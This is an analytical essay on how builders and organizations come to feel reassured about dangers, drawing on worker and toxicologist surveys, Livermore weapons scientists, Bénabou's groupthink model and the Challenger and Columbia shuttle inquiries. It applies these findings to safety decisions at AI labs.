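Akerlof and Dickens supported their assumptions with psychology experiments and anecdotes, not with measurements of what workers believed. In Econlib's *Job Safety*, the economist Kip Viscusi describes a survey of 496 workers' beliefs about the danger of their jobs. In women's outerwear and other industries that had at most five disabling injuries for every million hours of work, 24% of the workers thought their jobs were dangerous. In industries with forty or more, such as logging and meat products, all of the workers did.

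This is strong evidence against the extreme case in the example, where the worker believes there is no risk at all, but much weaker evidence against milder self-reassurance. If every worker thought their risk was half what it really is, loggers would still see more danger in their jobs than dressmakers would in theirs, and all the loggers might still call their jobs dangerous. To detect this error, researchers would have to ask workers to estimate their risk as a number and compare it with the true rate.

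Wage data provide similar evidence. Viscusi reports that workers with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 earned $300 to $500 a year extra. This is consistent with Akerlof and Dickens's model, in which workers know the risk when they take the job and demand extra pay for it. Viscusi's earlier work, as recounted in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984), is harder to reconcile with the model. It found that the workers who perceived risks in their jobs also earned more for them. If the model were right, many people would be collecting the extra pay while denying the danger.

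Wages also can't show whether people underestimate a risk or mind it less. According to Econlib, coal miners and firefighters received about $600,000 in extra pay for each expected death, compared with $3 million to $5 million in moderately risky blue-collar jobs. At the lower rate, a worker who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year earns an extra $600 a year. He might accept that because danger doesn't bother him much, or because he values his safety at $3 million per expected death but thinks the risk is 1 in 5,000.

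More than a third of workers who quit manufacturing jobs did so after discovering that the hazards were greater than they had first believed. These workers were too optimistic at first but corrected their beliefs, which people in the model can't easily do. The workforce that remained may also have been calmer because they left.

The model also predicts that workers decline protection worth having. Workers do skip precautions, but often for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reviewed computer-related accidents, including deaths involving industrial robots. He writes in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that in nearly all serious robot accidents, someone had stepped within reach of a robot that still had power. They may have been cleaning it or fixing a small fault, and pressure to keep up production may have discouraged them from switching it off,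 even if they knew the risk well.

The survey of 496 workers also tested the model where it was least likely to succeed, because workers such as loggers see their coworkers get hurt and so have clear evidence of the danger. Viscusi notes that workers know much less about poorly understood health hazards. Some of these, such as asbestos, cause harm decades later. Both the experiments on ambiguous patterns and Bénabou and Tirole's model suggest that self-reassurance is easier in those conditions. Engineers at an AI lab who worry about a catastrophe that has never happened are closer to the position of asbestos workers than to that of loggers.

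### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists often have to judge a hazard from ambiguous evidence, such as whether a chemical that causes cancer in rats will also cause it in people. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about such questions. Industry toxicologists saw chemicals as more benign than university and government toxicologists did. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues sent a similar survey to all 490 members of Canada's toxicology society in 1993, and 150 replied.

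The Canadian survey included two statements about animal studies. One was the general claim that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The other was about a finding of harm: if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. The table gives the share who agreed.

| Employer | General statement, Canada | Cancer statement, Canada | Cancer statement, US |
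|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68.2% | 42.1% | 22% |
| Universities | 71.7% | 58.3% | 48.9% |
| Government | 68.4% | 56.4% | 52.7% |

The Canadian groups trusted animal studies about equally until the studies found cancer. Agreement then fell by 26 points in industry, 13 in universities and 12 in government. *Intuitive Toxicology* by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, a shorter report of the American survey, says that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others in animal tests generally. Trusting a method until it gives an unwelcome answer looks very much like motivated reasoning.

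The Canadian groups were small, however, with 37 to 60 people in each, so the 16-point gap between industry and universities could be due to chance if it stood alone. It is more credible because the American survey had found a larger gap in the same direction, and a British survey, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, found that toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favorably than those in universities.

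Even if the gap is real, these surveys can't separate three explanations for it:

- **Self-selection.** People who already thought chemicals fairly harmless may have been more willing to work for chemical companies.
- **Knowledge.** The Canadian toxicologists in industry had more experience of product testing and of working with humans. They may have seen more chemicals that harmed rats but not people.
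- **Motive.** Their salaries depended on selling chemicals, and they may not have wanted to think that their products caused cancer.

One part of the Canadian survey makes self-selection more plausible. Slovic and colleagues gave the toxicologists the results of four animal studies of an unnamed "Chemical B" and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight agreed with the majority of an official expert panel on all four. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer also tended to see more danger in nuclear power plants, and were more likely to be women. A toxicologist's general attitude to risk thus seems to affect how she reads ambiguous data, and that attitude may well have formed before she took the job.

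The surveys also don't show which group was right. Academics might have been too alarmed, and regulators have their own reasons to take hazards seriously. Following the same toxicologists from graduate school into their first jobs would help rule out self-selection, but it would not show whether any change in their views came from knowledge or from motive.

The larger gap was between toxicologists and the public. For 36 of 38 items, Canadians in general were more likely than toxicologists to call the item a "high risk." Much of this gap came from the toxicologists' greater knowledge rather than from self-reassurance. Many members of the public wrongly thought that any exposure to a cancer-causing chemical would probably give a person cancer. Still, about 30% of the toxicologists said they tried hard to avoid chemicals in their daily lives.

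### Learning to feel safe at Livermore

Surveys measure what people believe at one moment, so they reveal little about how a workplace might change those beliefs. In 1987 the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson moved to Livermore, California, to study this among scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. He had been an antinuclear activist and had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. He published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. He found that the scientists did not fear the weapons they made, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. They weren't all hawks. About three-quarters were active Christians, and some had opposed the Vietnam War.

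Gusterson mostly described ordinary working life. New designers learned their trade by taking part in nuclear tests, which were hard to carry out. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Gusterson writes that the tests assessed people as much as weapons. Each success strengthened the designers' sense that competent people could control nuclear weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book, explains that this feeling of mastery carried over to deterrence, the policy of preventing war by threatening retaliation. Many of the scientists believed their bombs would never be used.

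A successful test is good evidence that the designers understand the bomb, but almost no evidence about whether a frightened government will refrain from using one. If Gusterson is right, successful tests still made the scientists more confident that governments would refrain, and this didn't require anyone to misread a test result.

Secrecy and technical language also distanced the scientists from disturbing thoughts. They couldn't discuss their projects at home, and one wife learned what her husband worked on only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson. Most of the scientists mentioned only in passing what their bombs might do to people. Gusterson contrasts three scientists who had seen nuclear explosions above ground. One described "a very spectacular result." Another found the sight stunning but felt a heavy foreboding, and kept having misgivings about the work. The third crouched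 in terror and wet himself, and eventually stopped working on such weapons.

These accounts make it plausible that routines can quiet fear, but they don't show that the routines caused the scientists' calm. Secrecy forced Gusterson to rely on interviews instead of watching people work, according to the review of *Nuclear Rites* on Danny Reviews. He had no comparison group of similar physicists in other jobs. People who were terrified of nuclear weapons were unlikely to apply, and at least one who became terrified left. The scientists' confidence in deterrence may also have been reasonable. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review, who had studied another nuclear weapons site, thought the scientists' investment in the work had blinded them, but conceded that they might be right.

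### The certainty trough

MacKenzie's research on nuclear missiles suggests that the people who do the technical work may be less confident than those who rely on it. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990) draws on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defense officials. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) looks at technology more generally and finds that confidence in a technology doesn't simply rise as people get closer to it.

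His diagram plots uncertainty against distance from the people who produce the knowledge. The producers are fairly uncertain. Uncertainty drops among people who are committed to the technology but only use the results, and this dip is the *certainty trough*. It then rises to its highest level among people who distrust the technology or prefer a rival one. In the missile case, these included the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who favored bombers and publicly questioned the missiles' accuracy.

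The trough can be explained simply by what people know, without reference to fear. An engineer who calculates a missile's accuracy knows which assumptions went into the figure and which are shaky, while an officer who plans an attack may receive only the figure. Nuclear weapons designers likewise told MacKenzie that knowing how their weapons would perform depended on human judgment as well as hard data and established theory.

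The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 divided Livermore in a similar way. Older scientists, who had learned from real explosions, thought bombs still had to be exploded to be tested, while younger ones had more faith in simulation. A retired designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgment. The older scientists had some grounds for caution, since experiments at the laboratory's giant laser were producing less energy than the codes predicted, according to a 2012 government report.

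But experts can have an interest in uncertainty too. If nobody could be sure of a weapon without testing it, the country would need to keep paying for tests and experienced designers. Livermore insisted in the 1980s that testing was necessary. In 1993, the director of one weapons laboratory told the energy secretary that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before. The government agreed to a program that initially cost $4.5 billion a year. Gusterson notes that Livermore reversed its position within a decade and built a consensus among its staff around the new one. MacKenzie also allows that the designers he interviewed may have had their own reasons for stressing judgment.

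The pattern has exceptions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modelers, and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting flaws in their models. She also found it hard to tell producers from users, because many groups contributed to each model. A blog post on the missile research, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the diagram treats political loyalty as a kind of distance. Goldwater's doubts had more to do with his preference for bombers than with his distance from the engineers.

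Still, the trough is a good reason not to assume that builders in general are optimists. Suppose an engineer thinks a system's chance of failure is between 1% and 20%, and her manager, who has read only her summary, puts it at 3%. Both are builders, but only the manager is likely to feel reassured. Investigators of the Challenger disaster found a similar gap between NASA's engineers and managers. The engineer may also be underestimating the risk, even though she is very unsure of the figure, but she has less reason to stop looking for problems.

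Some builders have worried enough about their technology to make it safer. MacKenzie estimated that computer-related accidents had killed no more than about 2,000 people worldwide by the early 1990s, which surprised him because software contained so many errors. He credited designers, who thought computers were dangerous and so were slow to trust them with critical controls and added mechanical safeguards and backups. He also warned that the good record could make people overconfident, and that overconfidence had already contributed to accidents.

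## How does private reassurance become an organization's view?

Before a release, a team, its managers and often a committee all look at the same evidence about a danger, and each could correct the others' mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, one person's excess optimism tends to cancel out another's excess worry. This works badly if one person's reassurance makes the next person more likely to be reassured. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models when that happens, and finds that it depends on whether people are better or worse off when their colleagues deny bad news.

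### Facing bad news or denying it

The model follows a group of people with a joint project through three periods:

1. Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. If it is bad, each person either faces it or denies it, for example by explaining it away or putting it out of mind.
2. Each person presses on with the project, at a cost in effort of *c*, or stops. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread about it.
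3. The result arrives, and each person gets a share of it.

A person's share of the result is

*θ* × [*α* × her own effort + (1 − *α*) × her colleagues' average effort]

A person's effort is 1 if she presses on and 0 if she stops. The project's value, *θ*, is positive after good news and may be negative after bad news. The part of her outcome that depends on her own action is *α*, and the rest depends on her colleagues. Her hope or dread is *s* times the share she expects, so *s* measures how much she enjoys or suffers the wait.

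Bénabou deliberately left the usual reasons why people copy each other out of his model. Everyone has the same information, so nobody learns anything by watching colleagues. Nobody punishes disagreement, and one person's effort doesn't make another's any more or less productive. Colleagues can affect a person's beliefs only by changing how bad the truth is for her. If their denial leads them to do damage, she has more to dread and more reason to deny the news herself, but if it leads them to do something useful, the truth is easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

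### Two outcomes from the same facts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 1 after good news and −1 after bad news, and that the news is good 90% of the time. An engineer's outcome depends 20% on what she does and 80% on what her colleagues do. The effort of pressing on lowers her payoff by 0.1, and *s* is 0.25. The news turns out to be bad.

| Her colleagues | The engineer | Effort | Share of the result | Hope or dread | Total |
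|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Faces the news and stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | Denies it and presses on | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Press on | Faces the news and stops | 0 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Press on | Denies it and presses on | −0.10 | −1.00 | +0.20 | −0.90 |

Facing the truth does her no harm if her colleagues stop. If they continue, she will lose 0.8 even if she stops, and facing the truth means dreading that loss in the meantime.

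Through denial she loses 0.30 whether her colleagues stop or press on, 0.10 in wasted effort and 0.20 in damage from her own action. But denial brings more relief when they press on. If they stop, it gives her hope worth 0.25, which is less than she loses. If they press on, it replaces dread of 0.20 with hope of 0.20, a gain of 0.40, so denial leaves her better off.

Her hope is slightly weaker in the last row because people in the model know their own habits. Someone who always denies bad news can't fully trust her impression that the news was good, so she is only 90% sure of it, while someone who normally faces the facts would be completely sure.

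A team will therefore go on facing the news if everybody faces it, and go on denying it if everybody denies it. Each member ends up with 0 in the first case and −0.90 in the second. Nobody in the team that denies the news gains by becoming a realist alone, since she would get −1.00. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible if *s* is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Below that range the team always faces the news, and above it the team always denies it.

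The group can even create denial that none of its members would engage in alone. If the engineer worked by herself and bore the whole result, she would lose 1.10 through denial and gain only 0.25 in hope, so she would face the news.

If the model is right, two labs with similar staff and the same test results could reach opposite views of the danger. Outsiders therefore could not treat a lab's calm as evidence that its results were good.

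Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where people share a common fate and can't easily leave, perhaps because their skills or savings are tied to the firm. He also expects it with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but occasionally disastrous. When the possible disaster is worse, people have more reason to be realistic because their own mistakes would do more harm, but they also have more to dread from their colleagues' mistakes, which encourages denial. Either effect can be stronger, so a worse possible disaster doesn't reliably reduce denial.

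Frontier AI labs fit much of this description, but in the basic model the group itself bears the losses. An engineer whose colleagues endanger only strangers has nothing to dread unless she cares about those strangers. An earlier draft, Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2008), covers a similar case, in which people feel distress at others' suffering and can each relieve a little of it. When there are too many victims for one person's help to make much difference, people are tempted to ignore the crisis, and more so if others are ignoring it too. An engineer who feels she can't stop a dangerous project might be similarly tempted to ignore the danger.

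### When shared optimism is useful

With one number changed, the project is still worth 0.2 after bad news. If everyone keeps working, each person gains 0.2 for an effort of 0.1. But an individual gets only a fifth of the benefit of her own effort, or 0.04, so anyone who accepts the news will stop. A team that denies the news keeps working and is better off.

Bénabou calls this group morale and gives sports teams as an example. Denial also spreads less easily in this case. The engineer gains 0.25 in hope from denial if her colleagues stop, but only 0.19 if they continue, because their work has already improved her prospects.

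There is some experimental evidence that this kind of morale is useful. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard general knowledge quizzes to change how able people thought they were, then gave them a team task. Overconfident people worked harder and left less of the work to their teammates, and their teams earned more.

Morale and harmful denial can feel the same to the people involved, but they differ in whether the project is still worth continuing after bad news. Researchers who stay hopeful about a difficult safety problem after a failed experiment may waste some time, but their persistence could benefit everyone. If they are equally hopeful about a filter that has failed its tests, they may release a dangerous model. Bénabou suggests that the optimism that helps people start a company can become dangerous once the company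 takes on projects with higher stakes.

### Leaders and bearers of bad news

In most organizations, managers' decisions affect workers more than workers' decisions affect managers. Workers may lose their jobs if a manager expands a doomed product, while the manager loses little if a worker puts too much effort into it. When this imbalance is large enough in the model, beliefs pass down the hierarchy, so workers deny bad news if their manager always denies it and face it if she does. They follow her into denial because hers has made their situation worse, and so harder to think about, not because they are obeying her or assuming that she knows more than they do.

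This prediction does not fit all the evidence. Engineers were less confident than the people who relied on their work, both in MacKenzie's certainty trough and at NASA. One reason may be that the model assumes everyone sees the same news, while some managers read only a summary. The model may therefore describe a leadership team better than it describes the relationship between executives and engineers.

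The model also explains why a group might sincerely promise to protect dissenters and then silence them. In the example where bad news makes the project worth −1, denial leaves each person 0.90 worse off when the news is bad, which happens 10% of the time. It leaves them 0.05 worse off when the news is good, because people who know they would have ignored bad news can't fully enjoy good news. The average loss is 0.135 per person, so before any news arrives, everyone would support a rule that protects people who report problems. Such a rule also discourages denial, since the bad news is likely to come up again anyway.

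The interests of an organization's members change once they have done the work and can't undo it. Hearing the truth would then only replace hope worth 0.20 with dread worth 0.25, so everyone would rather not hear it. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. A warning before they act is more useful, but they benefit fully only if they all stop together, and they may suspect the dissenter's motives.

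The case for protecting dissent is weaker if people don't realize that they deny bad news. They can then enjoy good news without doubting it, and Bénabou notes that denial could even make them better off on average.

Leaders may also never hear the bad news. In a laboratory experiment, Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, gave advisers information about the harm that a decision-maker's choices would do to other people. The advisers held back about a quarter of this information because of their own preferences about the ethical dilemma, not to compete with other advisers. A leader who would have listened to a warning might therefore get a reassuring report from a subordinate who found the warning uncomfortable.

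### Routines that keep anxiety away

In Bénabou's model, people reassure themselves by changing what they believe. The British psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies Lyth thought they could also do it by how they organize their work. Her 1960 study, *A Case-Study in the Functioning of Social Systems as a Defence against Anxiety*, began when a London teaching hospital asked for help because its system for assigning student nurses to wards seemed close to breaking down. She and her colleagues interviewed nurses and observed them at work.

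The nurses spent their days with people who were suffering or dying, and some of their tasks were frightening or disgusting. Menzies Lyth noticed that the hospital's routines distanced them from this. A nurse did a few tasks for many patients instead of fully looking after a few, and the hospital often moved student nurses between wards. Nurses might call a patient "the liver in bed 10." They followed fixed procedures even where they could have used their own judgment. They also checked decisions repeatedly and passed them to their superiors, so it was often unclear who was responsible for what.

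She interpreted these practices as a social defense against anxiety. Nobody had designed them for that purpose, but they spared nurses from feeling close to a patient or taking full responsibility for a decision. She also thought they worked badly, because nurses never learned to cope with their anxiety and lost much of the satisfaction of caring for people. Many students left before finishing their training.

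Routines like these could reassure an organization even if nobody in it underestimates a risk. Suppose a lab divides its safety review among twelve teams, and each correctly reports that its part meets the standard. Everyone can feel that they have done their job, even if nobody has asked whether the model as a whole is safe to release. The technical routines at Livermore may have worked similarly.

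But Menzies Lyth's explanation is hard to test. Hospitals have ordinary reasons for such routines, since inexperienced students who often change wards need standard procedures, and a second check can catch a wrong dose. She studied one hospital and didn't compare it with similar workplaces where the work was less distressing. The nurses couldn't confirm or deny her account, because she thought the defenses were largely unconscious. Almost any result would also fit it, since she could take calm nurses as evidence that the defense was working and anxious nurses as evidence that it was failing.

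A better test would change the routines on some wards, chosen at random, so that each nurse looked after a few patients from admission to discharge. If the old routines had been holding anxiety back, nurses on those wards should become more anxious at first, even if their workload stayed the same. This would show whether the routines had the effect she described, but not why the hospital had adopted them.

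### Janis and the trouble with groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink". His *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) compared American foreign policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with decisions he thought had gone well, such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In the groups that failed, members felt invulnerable, explained away warnings, took their own morality for granted and held crude views of their opponents. They kept their doubts to themselves, mistook silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who disagreed. Some also shielded the group from unwelcome information.

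Janis blamed this mainly on cohesion. Members of a close-knit group can come to value agreement more than a realistic view of their options, especially if they are under stress, cut off from outside advice and led by someone who makes a preference clear from the start.

Janis already knew how each decision had turned out when he looked for these symptoms, and Bénabou notes that later researchers criticized his account of the episodes. In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made the broader criticism that most of the support for groupthink came from case studies of fiascoes, which can't show how often the same symptoms precede good decisions.

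Experiments have supported only parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. In 1977, Matie Flowers gave small teams a problem to solve and varied their cohesion and their leaders' behavior. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leaders pushed their own view. But cohesion, the main cause in Janis's theory, made no clear difference. Research reviewed in *Wishful thinking: a group approach* (Saucet, 2014) found that groups were overconfident, but less so than individuals, and suggested that disagreement and shared information help groups judge more realistically.

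The weak results for cohesion don't count for much against Bénabou's model, because he defines cohesion as the share of a person's fate that depends on her colleagues, while Janis was mainly concerned with friendliness and team spirit. Students who meet for an hour can feel close to each other, but they don't lose their careers if the group makes a mistake. A lab's staff might dislike each other and still share a fate.

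### Evidence from real organizations

An organization can appear more reassured than its members are. Employees may keep quiet because they fear their boss or don't want to look incompetent, so the official view leaves out their doubts. Bénabou argues that such doubts should show up in what people do privately, especially with their own money.

Bénabou points to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved out of it, although he says they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. This is evidence against the idea that they all saw the collapse coming and only pretended to be confident. But people also leave their savings alone out of loyalty or inertia. These cases have the same weakness as Janis's, since Bénabou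 selected them from firms that failed. He acknowledged that no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market yet existed.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, provide better evidence about private beliefs. They examined the personal home purchases and sales of people who worked in mortgage securitization, the business of turning home loans into investments. If these people had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought especially aggressively. According to Bénabou's description of an earlier version of the study, they were more likely to buy at the peak and slower to sell when prices fell than comparison groups such as analysts who covered companies outside housing.

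This makes it unlikely that most of them were knowingly selling bad investments. It does not show that they caught their optimism from one another, since they may have been optimists before they joined, or their firms may have given them all the same misleading data. In a column about the research, Cheng, Raina and Xiong say only that wishful thinking "may have led to contagious over-optimism." Bénabou and Tirole caution that most organizational failures involve bad incentives as well as bad beliefs.

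Other research supports the model's assumption that people can misremember bad news. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who repeatedly competed for rewards and learned how they had ranked each time. Despite this feedback, the managers were overconfident about their future performance and remembered their past performance as better than it was. The two errors tended to occur in the same people. The study examined managers' views of themselves and did not test whether those views spread to others.

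Experiments on how beliefs spread have given mixed results:

- Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, asked people how well they had done on an IQ test compared with others. Partway through, each person could see the beliefs of someone with a similar score. This greatly increased their initial bias, while objective public information did not.
- In an online experiment by Grunewald et al., communication between people with the same bias reduced their motivated beliefs. It had the opposite effect when they had already seen a range of outside opinions.
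- Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, found that people bet too heavily on outcomes they wanted. Other traders took these bets as a sign of good information and became more optimistic themselves.

In these experiments, people responded to what others said, believed or did. Optimism could spread through a team in the same ways, for example if members copy a respected colleague who seems confident. In Bénabou's model, by contrast, denial spreads because people will be hurt by each other's mistakes. To test that, researchers would have to vary how much one person's mistake harms another while keeping the information people receive the same.

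Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) designed an experiment much closer to this. Participants choose whether to learn a fact that affects their payoffs, and the experiment tests whether their choice depends on what others choose. According to the theory behind it, when one person's ignorance harms others, it may make them more likely to choose ignorance, make them less likely to, or have no effect on their choice. But the experiment concerns people who avoid bad news, while a team with a failed safety test already has the bad news and would have to talk itself out of believing it.

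## What did the inquiries into the shuttle, Fukushima and Titan find?

Official inquiries can show what builders believed about a particular danger better than surveys can, because investigators can obtain internal memos and question witnesses under oath. But inquiries have the same weaknesses as Janis's case studies, since investigators look only at disasters and already know the outcome.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that disasters such as Challenger and Fukushima were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. But people can know about a hazard without thinking it likely. The inquiries are most useful where they show how people came to accept hazards they knew about.

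### Challenger and the damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, but the cold that morning had stiffened the rubber, so it sealed badly.

The designers had not intended hot gas to damage the rings at all. But NASA found erosion on a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and more on several flights in 1984 and 1985. Each time, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, decided the damage was limited and the shuttle could safely fly again.

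In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman described how officials treated the damage as evidence of safety. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three." Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, he argued, the design has failed and there was no safety factor. NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was only a curve fitted to past data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve.

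The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill people. Thiokol first recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers challenged this, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then approved the launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

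The engineers could have made a better case with the data they had. The discussion that night covered only the flights with damaged rings. One of these was at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The engineers who opposed the launch hadn't made this comparison either, so the failure to make it is not a sign that people were protecting a comfortable belief.

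### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Past experience did not support the managers. The launch range's safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that very careful selection and inspection of parts might reduce this to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

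Not all the engineers were more worried than the managers. For the shuttle's main engines, Feynman collected four separate estimates of the chance of failure:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
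| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers who built the engines estimated the risk to be about 30 times lower than the NASA engineers did. This fits the idea that builders are optimistic about their own work, but Feynman didn't record how either group reached its figure.

NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, or about one in every 68 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million.

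Even the worried engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. In 2011, NASA analysts used knowledge gained over the whole program to estimate that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on those flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end. The engineers could hardly have learned this from the flight record, because twenty-four successes followed by one loss are about equally likely whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

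### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's documents and interviewing people involved in the launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Engineers would find unexpected damage, treat it as a possible danger, analyze it and decide that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, they came to expect that amount of damage. Somewhat worse damage then looked like a small change from the last flight, even though it was a large departure from the design.

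Feynman's account of the engines' turbine blades shows how this can happen to a written rule. NASA originally certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice that long. Then cracks appeared in the blades, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA responded by setting the limit at that figure. People defended this as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900. But two others that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, so by its definition no engine had ever failed.

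In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules, and the engineers who opposed the launch had helped approve earlier flights with damaged rings. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) see the same pattern in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They contrast it with the "amoral calculator" theory, in which managers break safety rules because they expect to gain by it. They write that the people who authorized the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe, and that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to stop one had to show that it was unsafe.

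Normalization of deviance doesn't require fear. A person with no feelings about the shuttle could have taken each of these steps by giving too much weight to the last successful flight. The commission documented other motives, including pressure to meet the launch schedule and Thiokol's wish to please its customer. Feynman wrote that managers may have given their figure of 1 in 100,000 to assure the government of NASA's success and keep its funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He did not choose between these explanations. Neither he nor the commission reported that managers had felt dread about the seals and then relief after accepting the damage.

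NASA's treatment of the shuttle's software is evidence that fear alone does not explain why others at the agency lowered their standards. The software staff had the same astronauts' lives to worry about, but Feynman found no sign that they were "gradually fooling" themselves. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious.

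### Columbia and the images NASA didn't get

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after accepting another kind of damage. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and all seven astronauts died.

The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable images. NASA came to see this as a maintenance problem, because crews always came back and technicians could repair the damage. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam broke off the same part of the fuel tank as it would on that last flight, and dented one of the boosters. This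 was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. NASA kept flying while it looked into the cause.

During Columbia's flight, engineers used a computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. They had little basis for trusting it, since it relied on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller. It predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but they discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. They wanted pictures of the wing, which the military might have been able to take from the ground or from space. The board counted three requests for images, and NASA's managers let none go ahead. The engineers had to show that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without them. One engineer wrote an email describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it to the managers.

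The managers had practical reasons to want the foam to be harmless. If it was dangerous, NASA would have had to delay the next flight and an important deadline for the International Space Station. The chair of the team managing the mission was also due to help manage the next launch. She wrote in an email that the earlier argument for continuing to fly after foam loss had been "lousy" and still was, but she didn't pursue the images.

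Some evidence suggests that managers preferred not to know. At a meeting during the flight, the chair said the foam wasn't really a factor because there was not much they could do about it. Wayne Hale, a NASA manager who had tried to get images, recalled in 2013 that a senior colleague had told him much the same, and had said that if the foam had damaged the shuttle, it was "probably better not to know." The colleague thought the astronauts would rather enjoy a successful flight and die suddenly than wait in orbit for their air to run out.

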